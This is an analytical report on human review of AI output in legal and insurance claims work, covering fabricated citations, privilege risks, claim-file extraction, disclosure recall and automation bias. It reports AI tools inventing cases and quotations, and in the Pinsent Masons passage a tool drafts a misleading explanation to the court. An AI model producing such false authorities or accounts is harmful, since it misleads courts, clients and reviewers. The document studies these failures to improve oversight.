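| Goldberg Segalla | One invented case | Existence |
| Goldberg Segalla's opponents | An invented quotation from a real judgment | Quotation |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | A non-existent case | Existence |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Misquoted statute; misdescribed authorities | Quotation; support |
| Pinsent Masons | Invented wording for a real rule | Quotation |

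None of these errors was an outdated authority, but checking for current law is still just as important. An outdated case looks like ordinary poor research, so a judge has little reason to treat it as an AI error.

### What the case counts leave out

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving AI fabrications. It held more than 1,350 cases when Letts cited it in *AI will hallucinate*, after the Sullivan & Cromwell apology. EDRM's article on the 2025 Alabama decision gave an earlier count of at least 234 worldwide, including 144 in the United States. The two counts may not use the same definition. Even if they do, the increase could come from more use of AI, more errors per document, or judges and opponents who now know to look for fabrications.

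Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI's help or how many fabrications went unnoticed. If lawyers and litigants had filed 1.35 million AI-assisted documents, 1,350 bad ones would be 0.1% of the total, but if they had filed only 13,500, it would be 10%.

Counts of court cases also combine cases involving law firms with cases involving people who had no lawyer. In at least three of the four other English cases that the High Court summarised in *Ayinde*, the parties represented themselves. The total is therefore weak evidence of the risk at a firm with supervisors and a law library.

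Whether an error is caught also depends on who reads the document. In the six American and English cases described above, opposing lawyers found the errors in four, and a judge or the judge's staff found them in two. No opposing lawyer or judge reads a letter to an injured driver who has no solicitor. The judge in the Pinsent Masons case made a similar point about uncontested applications, where no opponent can correct the court. A claims company should therefore check the law in a letter to an unrepresented claimant as carefully as in a letter to a solicitor.

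### Testing a legal research tool

Legal publishers sell research tools that search the publisher's own collection of cases before a model writes the answer. This should lead to fewer invented cases, but a tool can still misread a real one. According to an article on Mondaq about the Pinsent Masons case, studies suggest these products give inaccurate answers too. The error rate depends on the tool, the area of law and the question, so a firm needs more specific evidence to choose its checks.

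In Demir's test with court opinions, models often picked an answer when none of the options was right. This suggests that a firm should include questions without a good answer in its own test, because a tool that finds the right case when one exists may still offer a poor match when none does.

A firm could take 100 research questions from closed matters, including 25 for which experienced lawyers found no supporting authority. Lawyers would run them through the tool as they would on a live case, open every citation and record the first check it failed. They should also record important authorities that the tool missed, because an answer can contain only genuine citations and still omit the case that defeats the argument.

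Even a good test result would not justify filing a document without checking its citations. If 2% of citations are false and the errors are independent, a document with ten citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one false citation. If the firm checks 100 citations and finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% for the error rate. At a 3% error rate, 26% of ten-citation documents would contain at least one false citation.

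### Why "check all output" failed as a rule

Every lawyer in these cases already had a duty to check. Pinsent Masons' policy required staff to check the facts in all AI output and a qualified person to check client work. In the Alabama case, the judge cited Butler Snow's repeated internal warnings and controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025). The High Court concluded from its own two cases that guidance alone was not enough.

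The rule did not determine who would open the source. At Butler Snow the drafter relied on the partner, while at Pinsent Masons the supervisors relied on the junior solicitor and on each other. If each of the four people who reviewed the Chicago brief had a 60% chance of catching the invented case, independently of the others, all four would have missed it only 2.6% of the time. One failure can't disprove those assumptions, but the evidence from the other firms suggests that reviewers often don't work independently, and an extra reader may reassure the others that someone has checked.

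A rule about AI output also fails when reviewers don't know they are looking at it. The drafter at Butler Snow and both supervisors at Pinsent Masons told the courts they hadn't known they were. A firm should therefore require the same check for every authority, including those a partner added or a barrister supplied.

People can check a document without testing any fact in it. Butler Snow's drafter checked the grammar, and Pinsent Masons' partner read the letter. Both could honestly have said they had reviewed the document. Neither process required them to show which source they had opened, or prevented the document from going out if they had opened none.

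These cases do not prove that policies and training are useless. Sullivan & Cromwell's safeguards failed on one motion, and Letts, who runs a consultancy, writes of them that "None of it worked". But nobody knows how many false citations the same safeguards caught in other motions, because a document corrected before filing doesn't become a court case. The instruction still depends on a busy person remembering it, and the firm can make the check harder to skip.

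### Links, automatic checks, a separate checker and a signed record

The simplest improvement is to link each citation to the exact paragraph of the authority. The reviewer then does not have to search for the passage, and a missing link is an obvious warning. The link should come from the legal database, because a model can generate a false link as easily as a false citation. Even a working link can lead to the wrong case. The number given for the invented housing case, for example, would have led to a genuine judgment on business rates.

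Giving the model the source text can also help. On 14 April, after the judge had challenged the quotation, Pinsent Masons' junior solicitor pasted the whole rule into the tool, which then correctly reported that the rule did not contain the quoted wording. This is only one example, and a few messages later the same tool drafted an unconvincing explanation of why the letter had cited the rule.

Automatic citation checks can go further by extracting every citation, looking it up, comparing the name with the reference and searching the source for the quoted words. The judge did much the same by hand when he searched the insolvency rules for phrases from the letter. These checks should catch most of the existence and quotation failures in the table. They may fail to find an unreported case, or may flag a real one because of a typing error, so a person has to resolve the mismatches.

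The software must also look for words presented as a quotation without quotation marks. Otherwise it would have missed the invented rule in the final version of Pinsent Masons' letter, which was in italics. It can't reliably determine whether a real case supports an argument, so a lawyer still has to read the passage.

Reviewing letters and court documents is the best use for a separate checker, someone who did not write the document or find its authorities. The checker works from a list of propositions and sources and records whether each source supports its proposition. They need the power to stop a filing, even when a senior partner added the citation. If each of the invented firm's 100 monthly defences cites three cases, checking them all at ten minutes a case would take about 50 hours a month. A small firm might have colleagues check each other's documents instead of employing a specialist.

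The checker connects these measures in a signed record, which lists for each authority the database used, the paragraph number, the relevant words, any later decision that affects the authority, and the time of the check. The filing system accepts only the version the checker signed. If anyone adds a case or alters a quotation afterwards, the system reopens that entry. At Pinsent Masons, reopening the entry would have sent the letter back to a supervisor when the quotation marks disappeared.

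The record should include a paragraph number and extract from each cited source, as well as a signature. Butler Snow's drafter told the court he understood that signing the motions made him responsible for their contents, yet he had not opened the cases. Requiring these details won't stop someone who is determined to lie, but they are difficult to supply honestly without opening the source. The record should also identify any text that came from AI, even though the same checks apply to the rest, so that a supervisor knows where to look if one citation turns out to be false.

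A firm with limited money should probably start by running the automatic check on every document and having a lawyer read each authority to confirm that it supports the claim and is still current law. Adding the signed record also costs little. Links make all of this faster but shouldn't count as a check on their own.

### Correcting a document that has already gone out

A firm that finds a false statement after sending a document needs to review the correction more carefully than the original. At Pinsent Masons, the same junior solicitor used the same tool to draft the letter explaining the error to the judge. The senior associate assumed the invented rule was a summary of real provisions and asked the solicitor to explain it that way. The solicitor pasted the associate's comments into the tool, which produced a list of provisions that fit this explanation. The partner never saw the letter,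 which misled the court a second time.

The judge suggested that he might have taken no further action if the firm had given the true explanation and apologised. Before anyone drafts a reply, therefore, someone who did not work on the original document should find out what happened by reading the conversation with the tool and asking the author which sources they opened. A model can tidy the wording afterwards, but it has no information about what the lawyers did unless they provide it.

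The firm should then look for the same error elsewhere. Sullivan & Cromwell rechecked its other filings in the case and told the judge it had found no more errors that it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). A claims company may have much more to search. If the invented firm finds that its model has misquoted a policy exclusion in one denial, it should search every letter that quotes the exclusion, reopen the claims it wrongly refused, and tell those claimants without waiting for them to complain.

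## Review when the model handles client data

Client data needs one review before it goes into a model, and the output needs another before anyone uses or releases it. A firm can correct a misquoted exclusion, even if it has to write to hundreds of claimants, but it can't reliably take back a medical report once a supplier has a copy.

Reviewing a model's output cannot undo the disclosure of client data in the prompt. If a handler pastes a claimant's psychiatric history into a free chatbot, the disclosure happens when the handler submits the text, even if the summary is flawless. In the earlier cost rule, the catch rate of any later review would be zero.

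### Who approves a tool, and for which data

A named person should approve each tool in advance, with advice from the firm's data protection and IT security staff. A handler with a deadline is the wrong person to decide whether a tool is safe. At the invented firm, one unsuitable setting could expose 2,000 people's medical details within weeks. The insurer normally controls the data, so the firm needs its agreement too. For legal advice and papers prepared for litigation, the insurer and its solicitor should decide together, because the right to withhold those papers belongs to the client.

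The SRA expects solicitors to satisfy themselves that client data stays in a secure environment and that unauthorised third parties can't access it. The supplier should not train models on the data without explicit authority or keep it longer than necessary. Paying for a tool does not guarantee any of this. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) lists other terms to check, including whether the supplier's staff read inputs, which subcontractors receive them, and whether the supplier will warn the customer if a government demands the data.

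| Check | What the approver establishes | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | How long the supplier keeps prompts, files and backups | A button that deletes a chat from the screen |
| Training | The contract forbids training on the firm's inputs | A setting that any user can change |
| Location | Every country where someone can store or open the data | The address of the supplier's head office |
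| Contract | The duties that bind the supplier and its subcontractors | Terms the supplier can change without notice |
| Access | Which people at the supplier and the firm can open the data | A statement that the data is encrypted |

A firm could adapt wording from an American court order. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) barred both sides from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract met certain conditions. According to the text quoted by Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the contract must forbid the provider from storing or using inputs for training, limit disclosure to third parties to what the service needs, and let the customer have the information deleted on request. ACEDS's *AI Work Product and the Protective Order Problem* notes that the party must also keep written documentation of these protections.

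The judge rejected the plaintiff's proposed "closed-circuit environment" because it addressed intruders but not what the platform itself does with data. An approver who asks only about hackers would make the same mistake. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* reports that the judge's conditions rule out most free and cheap tools. She accepted that this could disadvantage people without lawyers. A claims company the size of the invented firm can afford a contract that meets the conditions.

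The approval should cover a particular product, account and kind of data, because one supplier may offer consumer and business accounts on different terms. It should lapse when the terms change. The firm also has to enforce it by blocking public chatbots on work computers and letting handlers reach the approved model only through the claims system. That system can send only the pages relevant to the task, leaving out, for example, a note about a miscarriage ten years ago when the model is valuing a wrist injury.

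Inspecting every upload for two minutes would take a person about 67 hours a month. It makes more sense for software to hold risky uploads, such as files containing a solicitor's letter or another claim's reference number, until a person has checked them.

### The Upper Tribunal's remarks on privilege

Privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer, and documents prepared for litigation, from the opponent and the court. The client can waive (give up) that right, and can also lose it by sharing the contents too widely.

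In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal questioned an immigration adviser who had cited a non-existent case. He said he had put draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them and uploaded Home Office decision letters for it to summarise. The judges observed that putting such letters into an "open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. They added in the headnote that anyone who does this should be referred to the Information Commissioner's Office.

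These remarks were not needed for the decision, so later courts need not follow them. The judges had to decide whether to refer the adviser to his regulators over the false citation, and did not because he had already reported himself. Nobody was asking to see the letters, so nobody argued about whether they were still privileged. But DAC Beachcroft describes the decision as the first in which an English court or tribunal addressed the issue directly, and the SRA has since repeated the warning in slightly softer terms, saying that privilege "may be permanently waived".

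Parts of the reasoning are questionable. Uploading a letter to ChatGPT gives it to OpenAI but does not make it public. "Open source" normally describes software whose code anyone can inspect, and a firm could run an open model on its own servers without sending data to anyone. The Home Office letters had come from the opposing side, so they were probably confidential but never privileged.

The judges also named Microsoft Copilot as a closed tool without these risks. Osborne Clarke's *Upper Tribunal gives strict warning on the privilege risks when using AI* (2026) says only that closed tools pose fewer risks, and warns that hardly any case law confirms how courts will treat them. That uncertainty does not justify using a public tool, because the firm would be risking its client's privilege on an unsettled point of law.

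### The divided American rulings

On 10 February 2026, two American judges reached opposite conclusions on whether a party could see its opponent's exchanges with an AI tool. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) in New York let prosecutors read about 31 documents that recorded Heppner's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. Heppner, who was accused of defrauding investors, had used Claude on his own initiative to work out a defence and later gave the results to his lawyers.

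Rakoff found no lawyer–client communication, because Claude is not a lawyer, and no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties. Heppner did not make the documents privileged by giving them to his lawyers afterwards. In a footnote that matters more for insurers, Rakoff wrote that even if Heppner had typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, he would have waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The judge left open whether the result would differ if lawyers directed the use of the tool, because it might then work much as a lawyer's agent does.

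In Michigan, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to let the defendants in *Warner v. Gilbarco* investigate how a woman representing herself had used AI. He relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes his view that AI programs are "tools, not persons". He reasoned that almost nothing written with modern software would keep the protection if uploading information were enough to lose it.

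Dominguez Braswell reached a similar result in *Morgan*, also for a plaintiff without a lawyer. But the National Law Review's *A Third Court Addresses AI Privilege and Protective Order Issues* (2026) reports that she ordered him to name the tool he had used, because the defendant needed to know where its confidential information might have gone. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* reports that a New York state court found her reasoning persuasive in June.

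The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. In federal civil cases, a procedural rule protects work product prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer, but *Heppner* was a criminal case. Work product also stays protected after disclosure to an outsider, unless the disclosure makes the opponent much more likely to get the material. Privilege for legal advice depends on keeping the advice confidential.

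None of these cases involved a claims handler. If a handler pasted a solicitor's advice into a public chatbot, the closest precedent would be the footnote in *Heppner*. The civil rulings would be of limited help because they concern work product. Gunderson Dettmer notes that most of those rulings involved people without lawyers, and that a business account supports confidentiality but doesn't create privilege by itself. All are trial-level decisions, so an appeal court could rule differently.

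### Why later review cannot undo a disclosure

In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a federal court in Kansas went further than *Morgan* and barred the use of public AI tools on any document the parties exchanged, confidential or not. According to Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery*, one reason was that nobody can in practice retrieve or delete data once a model has been trained on it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers and leaves no separate record of a medical report for the supplier to remove.

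Even if the supplier does not train a model on the report, it may hold the report in logs and backups, and its staff or subcontractors may have read it. A firm that discovers a mistaken upload should still demand deletion at once, ask for written confirmation and tell the insurer, because this limits further copying. But if an opponent has read the insurer's legal advice, a court can only restrict how they use it.

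### Extracting facts from a claim file

An approved tool can still extract the wrong facts. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, which the Casualty Actuarial Society funded, is a detailed attempt to control that risk. Its researchers defined 36 variables that actuaries might want from a claim file, such as injury severity and the chance of litigation, and tested 14 of them. The software read each document separately, then combined the results for the whole claim. It used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model.

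The researchers built four safeguards into the process:

- The model had to choose from fixed categories for qualities such as severity, with "unknown" for cases where the file held too little information.
- Each entry needed a reason and a citation to the document behind it.
- Each entry carried a confidence score, and low scores went to a person.
- Software checked that the figures agreed, for example that the cost so far did not exceed the predicted final cost.

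They warn that these safeguards cannot fully prevent "coherent-but-incorrect extractions", in which the entries fit together but misrepresent the source. Suppose a medical report mentions an operation on the claimant's shoulder in 2021, three years before her accident. The model records a major shoulder injury, surgery and a high expected cost. All three entries use permitted categories, cite a real page and are consistent with each other.

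The test results are encouraging but limited. Two pharmacists scored the output for 20 claims on ten measures each, from 1 to 5, and their average scores were 4.01 and 4.22. Each score shows how strongly a pharmacist agreed with a statement about the output's quality, so an average of 4 doesn't mean that 80% of entries were right. The pharmacists' scores differed by two points or more in 38 of the 200 assessments. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with partial credit for near-misses, was 0.53 out of a possible 1, which the researchers call moderate. Because the pharmacists disagreed this often, their average scores are a rather imprecise measure of the model's quality.

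The files were also easier than real ones. A model wrote the medical notes, phone transcripts and letters from artificial patient records, and the researchers acknowledge that such text tends to follow patterns models recognise well.

A separate demonstration used 420 synthetic claims to estimate how much the insurer still had to pay. Actuaries usually project this from the way earlier claims grew. When the researchers projected all the claims together, they overestimated the unpaid amount by 6.5%. The error fell to 4.0% when they first divided the claims into minor, moderate and major using the model's severity labels. Because most of the money had already been paid, the error as a share of the total cost fell only from about 0.19% to 0.11%. The researchers say the difference was not statistically significant. A more accurate total also gives little assurance about any single file.

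### Checking each field against its source

A reviewer should see every extracted field beside a link to the page it came from. The next table continues the shoulder example with a nine-page medical report.

| Field | Model's entry | Link | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident date | 14 March 2024 | Claim form, page 1 | The entry is right |
| Shoulder | Major injury, surgery | Medical report, page 6 | The surgery took place in 2021 |
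| Recovery period | Nine months | Medical report, page 8 | The entry is right |
| Other injuries | None | No link | Page 7 mentions ringing in the ears |

Omissions are harder to see than false entries. The reviewer can find the false shoulder entry in seconds by opening page 6. But no entry directs them to a page for the missing injury, so they will find it only by reading the report and checking what the extract leaves out.

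Ordinary software settings can cause omissions even when the model makes no mistakes. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* describes a prototype that skips very short documents, typically those under 50 characters, to avoid wasting money on empty files. A handler's note reading "Clmt now also reports neck pain" has only 31 characters, so it could be skipped. The prototype also filters out extractions that score below 0.7, and phone transcripts typically scored between 0.65 and 0.80. When it combines documents, it gives a phone transcript less than half the weight of a doctor's letter. These rules are sensible for resolving contradictions, but they make the prototype more likely to miss an injury the claimant has mentioned only on the phone.

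A firm can make omissions easier to find. The extract should distinguish "none", which needs a source, from "not found". The screen can mark the pages that no entry came from, so the reviewer starts with those. In the example, it would have marked page 7. For a summary, the handler can read the source first, note the facts that affect the claim's value, and then check that each one appears in the summary.

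The study also recommends monitoring how often each field contains an entry. If about 70% of the invented firm's claims normally include a second type of injury and the figure drops to 55% one month, the model or the scanner has probably gone wrong, because chance would rarely move it by more than two points across 2,000 claims. This check finds a general failure but not one claimant's missing injury. It also can't detect a field that lists one injury where there should be two.

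Opening six links per claim at 15 seconds each would take the firm about 50 hours a month for 2,000 claims. Spending five minutes reading each medical report would take about 167 hours, but handlers in England have to consider the report before making an injury offer anyway.

### Sorting documents for disclosure

In litigation, each side normally has to look for relevant documents and give them to the other. A language model can sort a large collection by comparing each document with a written description of the issues. The main danger is that the model will discard a relevant document, because normally nobody will look at it again.

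Suppose an insurer sues a group it suspects of staging collisions, and has 100,000 emails and file notes. The model selects 10,000 and discards 90,000. Lawyers read the 10,000 and confirm that 8,640 are relevant. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that the search found:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + relevant documents missed)

The lawyers know how many relevant documents the review found but not how many it missed. To estimate the number missed, they read a random sample of 1,500 documents from the discarded pile, which is sometimes called an elusion test. If six are relevant, that is 0.4% of the sample, or about 360 relevant documents in the whole pile. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, is then 8,640 ÷ 9,000, or 96%.

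The 95% Wilson interval for that 0.4% is about 0.18% to 0.87%, or roughly 165 to 780 missed documents, which puts recall between about 92% and 98%. At a minute per document, reading the sample takes 25 hours, compared with 1,500 hours for the whole pile.

The lawyers should not judge the search by the discarded pile alone. If they had confirmed only 400 relevant documents and found the same six in the sample, recall would have been about 53%. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because with 9,000 relevant documents in the collection, a model that discarded everything would classify 91% of documents correctly without finding any relevant ones.

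The result also depends on the reader. A lawyer who knows that the model rejected all 1,500 documents may skim them, so the firm should mix in some that the model selected, unmarked. If the reader recognises only 80% of relevant documents, finding six implies that the sample contains 7.5 and the pile 450, and estimated recall drops to about 95%.

Even when recall is high, the model can miss an email that decides the case. The sample probably won't include that email, because each discarded document has only a one in 60 chance of being drawn. The lawyers should therefore also search the discarded documents for key names, dates and phrases, and read the six missed documents to see what they have in common. If all six are scanned handwritten notes, the firm should have people read the other handwritten notes, then test the remaining documents with a new sample.

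Enthusiasm for using current models for this work far exceeds the evidence that they do it well. The Upper Tribunal described specialist legal software as of enormous benefit in large disclosure exercises, but gave no measurements. The actuarial study did not test this work, since its model extracted facts from files that someone had already assembled. A recall figure from one case would not show how well a model would perform in another, because each dispute has its own definition of relevance and mix of documents. The test of the discarded pile takes little enough work to repeat in every case.

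The firm should also keep its instructions to the model, the model version and the list of documents each run selected. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling in which a US district judge held that the prompts an expert's team had used to choose documents for her to review were part of the basis for her opinions. The team had no complete record of those prompts. The firm can store its record in its own system and still require the supplier to delete the supplier's copy.

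### Redaction and release

Before documents leave the firm, someone has to remove privileged advice and other people's private details. An error rate that is acceptable for finding relevant documents may be far too high for this task. If the model missed privileged advice in 0.4% of the 8,640 documents, the opponent would receive about 35 documents containing it. Software should search the whole set for the names and email addresses of the insurer's lawyers, and a lawyer should read every document it finds.

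Redaction means blacking out the parts of a document that the recipient is not allowed to see. A model can propose which passages to black out, but a single miss may reveal what the other redactions hide. If a model finds 99% of such passages, it has about a 13% chance of finding them all in a file that contains 200, assuming that its errors are unrelated. A name blacked out on page 3 may also appear in a file name, an email footer or a hidden comment.

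The reviewer needs to check the finished redacted file rather than the draft with the proposed boxes. They should search it for names, dates of birth and reference numbers that should have been removed, and try to copy the text under the black boxes, because some software covers the words without deleting them. They should also look for excessive redaction, because a model that blacks out every medical detail may hide evidence the other side is entitled to see.

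A correctly redacted file can still go to the wrong person. If the invented firm attached another claimant's medical report to one in 1,000 of its monthly offer letters, two people's records would be exposed each month. Software can check the recipient's address against the claim record, and the name and claim number in each attachment against those in the letter. It can then block the message if anything differs. For medical records and privileged papers, a handler should then open each attachment and confirm the recipient before sending. As with offers, the model should not have a login that lets it send the message.

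## Making sure the reviewer catches errors

The invented firm's figures so far are based on the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of material errors. A real firm could have a person review every offer, letter and attachment and still catch almost no errors, and its approval log would show only that someone approved each output. The catch rate depends on whether reviewers see the model's answer before forming their own, how often the model has been right before, how much time reviewers have, whether they have the original documents, and whether they are free to disagree.

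### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The best-known example is PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that the news organisation ProPublica reported on in March 2023. PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and queued the mismatches for a company doctor to deny. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds.

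At that average, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes per file, the doctors could have read at most 1,200 of them in that time, or 0.4%.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It described PXDX as a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for common, low-cost services and did not use AI. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they denied nobody care. Cigna was right that PXDX was not a language model, and software that matches codes can't invent a diagnosis. But a denial could still leave the patient with the bill, and a doctor's signature implies that the doctor considered the case.

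Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 the federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed, including an argument that the patients' plans promised a decision by a medical director. The judge was deciding whether the allegations could support a claim, not whether they were true.

Batch approval is arguably more dangerous with a language model than with a code-matching rule. Checking the rule once covers every claim in the batch, but a model can process one medical report correctly and make a mistake on the next. Knight describes much the same practice with newer AI systems, where reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, skim the rest and approve the batch, and the system records the reviewer's name and the time of approval.

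### What happens when professionals see a wrong answer

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have plenty of time. People who see an answer before working out their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI draft is an especially strong anchor for lawyers because it looks like something a lawyer would write. In an example by Rafael Patron in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), a partner checks the six citations in an AI-drafted research note, finds them all genuine, reads the conclusion and signs off the note without testing the reasoning. A trainee would probably have hedged a sentence or written a thin paragraph where they were unsure, but the AI-drafted note reads as finished throughout.

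The best controlled evidence on how wrong model output affects its users comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

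Reading a wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect than that, because half of the altered group's recommendations were still correct and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model. The result applies fairly well to claims work in one respect, because the physicians, like a handler with a medical report, had the facts and the skill to reach their own answer. But the cases were fictional, and a claims department would soon stop using a model that was wrong half the time.

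Professionals can read the evidence correctly and still follow the wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast scans and chose what to do next. When the AI estimate was wrong, they changed the treatment plan to follow it in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. A claims handler might similarly note that an injured wrist will take twelve months to heal, then approve a valuation based on four months. The reviewer therefore has to check both the facts and whether the figure follows from them.

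Reviewers sometimes make the same mistake as the model without seeing its output. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who could see a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong answer in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the software hid its wrong suggestions, physicians still gave the same wrong answer 40.4% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. A firm that counts every shared mistake as over-reliance will overestimate the problem, because some medical reports lead to the same error whether a person or a model reads them.

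### Trust built by correct answers

Reviewers have good reason to trust a model that is usually right, but that trust makes the remaining errors harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists.

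Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much those ten contributed. It also used simulated suggestions and scored only one category per scan, whereas a handler would have a whole file to review. Even so, a fall that large among people with years of practice is a good reason not to rely on seniority alone.

The invented firm's reviewers would see far longer runs of correct answers. At 12 minutes a review and five hours of reviewing a day, a handler checks 25 valuations. With a 2% error rate, they would encounter one material error every two days. If the firm sent them only the 400 low-confidence valuations, of which 8% are wrong, they would encounter two a day. Reviewers who find errors regularly have more reason to keep looking, so routing by confidence may have a benefit that the cost rule leaves out.

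Routing low-confidence cases to people won't remove the problem, though. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that went to people because a model had low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and when people saw its suggestions, they adopted the wrong ones 61% of the time. A firm should at least tell reviewers why a valuation has reached them, since a figure looks equally sound whether the model's confidence score was high or low.

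Claims staff may be more sceptical than these participants. TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026) reports a Glassdoor analysis in which 98% of the adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative. One adjuster described having to correct faulty claim summaries and move misclassified files. But people who post about their employer are not a random sample, and people who dislike a tool may still miss its errors. A staff survey is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether reviewers catch errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot mostly with nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them.

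### When review did improve accuracy

Review can work well if the task and the interface suit it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in which the defendant had not responded and the court had to decide whether the creditor's papers were in order. Their experiment is probably the closest one to claims work, because the reviewer compares a file of about 55 pages with a list of fixed requirements.

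The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and linked its reasons to highlighted passages in the file. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it avoided.

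The average does not show how the results varied by type of error. Where the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, students without the assistant caught 61% of the 18 defects and students with it caught 94%. For defects serious enough to block the judgment, the figures were 73% and 82%, but there were only 11 of these, so the difference was one defect. Much of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms. Students using the assistant also scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on most requirements, but that difference was not statistically significant.

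The result should also apply to checking dates, sums and documents in a claim file. It is weaker evidence for valuing a knee injury, because no passage in the file contains the answer.

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments across many tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before current models. A newer trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found the same pattern. Physicians with a model scored 27.5 points higher than colleagues without one, but 11.5 points lower than the model alone.

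An average score is the wrong measure for some claims decisions, because a firm may need a reviewer to catch one ruinous error even if the reviewer makes routine valuations slightly worse. But the finding is still a reason to compare error rates before and after review. If the rate is no lower after review, the review has added only cost and delay.

### How many reviews fit into a month

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and recording the reasons takes another two. Reviewing 2,000 valuations a month then takes 400 hours. A handler who spends five hours a day on reviews, and the rest on calls and other work, has 105 hours for them in a month of 21 working days, so the invented firm needs four reviewers before it allows for holidays or sickness.

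If there are only two reviewers, they have 210 hours between them, or about six minutes per valuation. The written workflow is the same, and the log still shows 2,000 approvals. To keep up, the reviewers must read faster, skip the medical report or work late.

Staff at the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied had about four minutes a case, by the researchers' estimate, to check more than a dozen requirements. The court rejected none of the 92 requests for judgment in a sample, although six had defects that should have blocked them. The researchers' assistants took 14 minutes a case, and the students had up to ten. Students without the AI still caught most of the serious defects, so time and an explicit checklist may have helped as much as the software did. The comparison with court staff was not controlled, because the two groups differed in other ways.

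Overload can even make reviewing everything worse than reviewing a selection. In the earlier example, 32 of the firm's 40 monthly errors were among the 400 low-confidence valuations. Reviewing those 400 takes 80 hours, and at a 60% catch rate it finds about 19 errors. Reviewing all 2,000 at the same catch rate would find 24. But if the extra work lowers the rate, the advantage soon disappears:

break-even catch rate = (32 × 60%) ÷ 40 = 48%

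If the catch rate fell below 48%, the firm would spend five times as many hours and catch fewer errors. At 40%, reviewers would find 16 of the 40 errors. No experiment described here shows how far the catch rate falls when a handler's time drops from 12 minutes to six, so the firm has to measure this itself.

In England, data protection law effectively requires a person's meaningful involvement in each injury offer, so the firm can't solve the problem by leaving offers unreviewed. It must hire more handlers, accept fewer claims, or take other work away from reviewers.

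### Measuring the catch rate

The most direct test is to plant known errors in the review queue and count how many the reviewers correct. Someone who knows the work edits finished valuations to include the kinds of mistake the model has made, such as a missed second injury or a recovery period counted from the wrong date. Obvious typing errors would overstate how well the reviewers catch mistakes. The claims system must mark the planted files in a way reviewers can't see and block them from going out, or the test could send a claimant a false offer.

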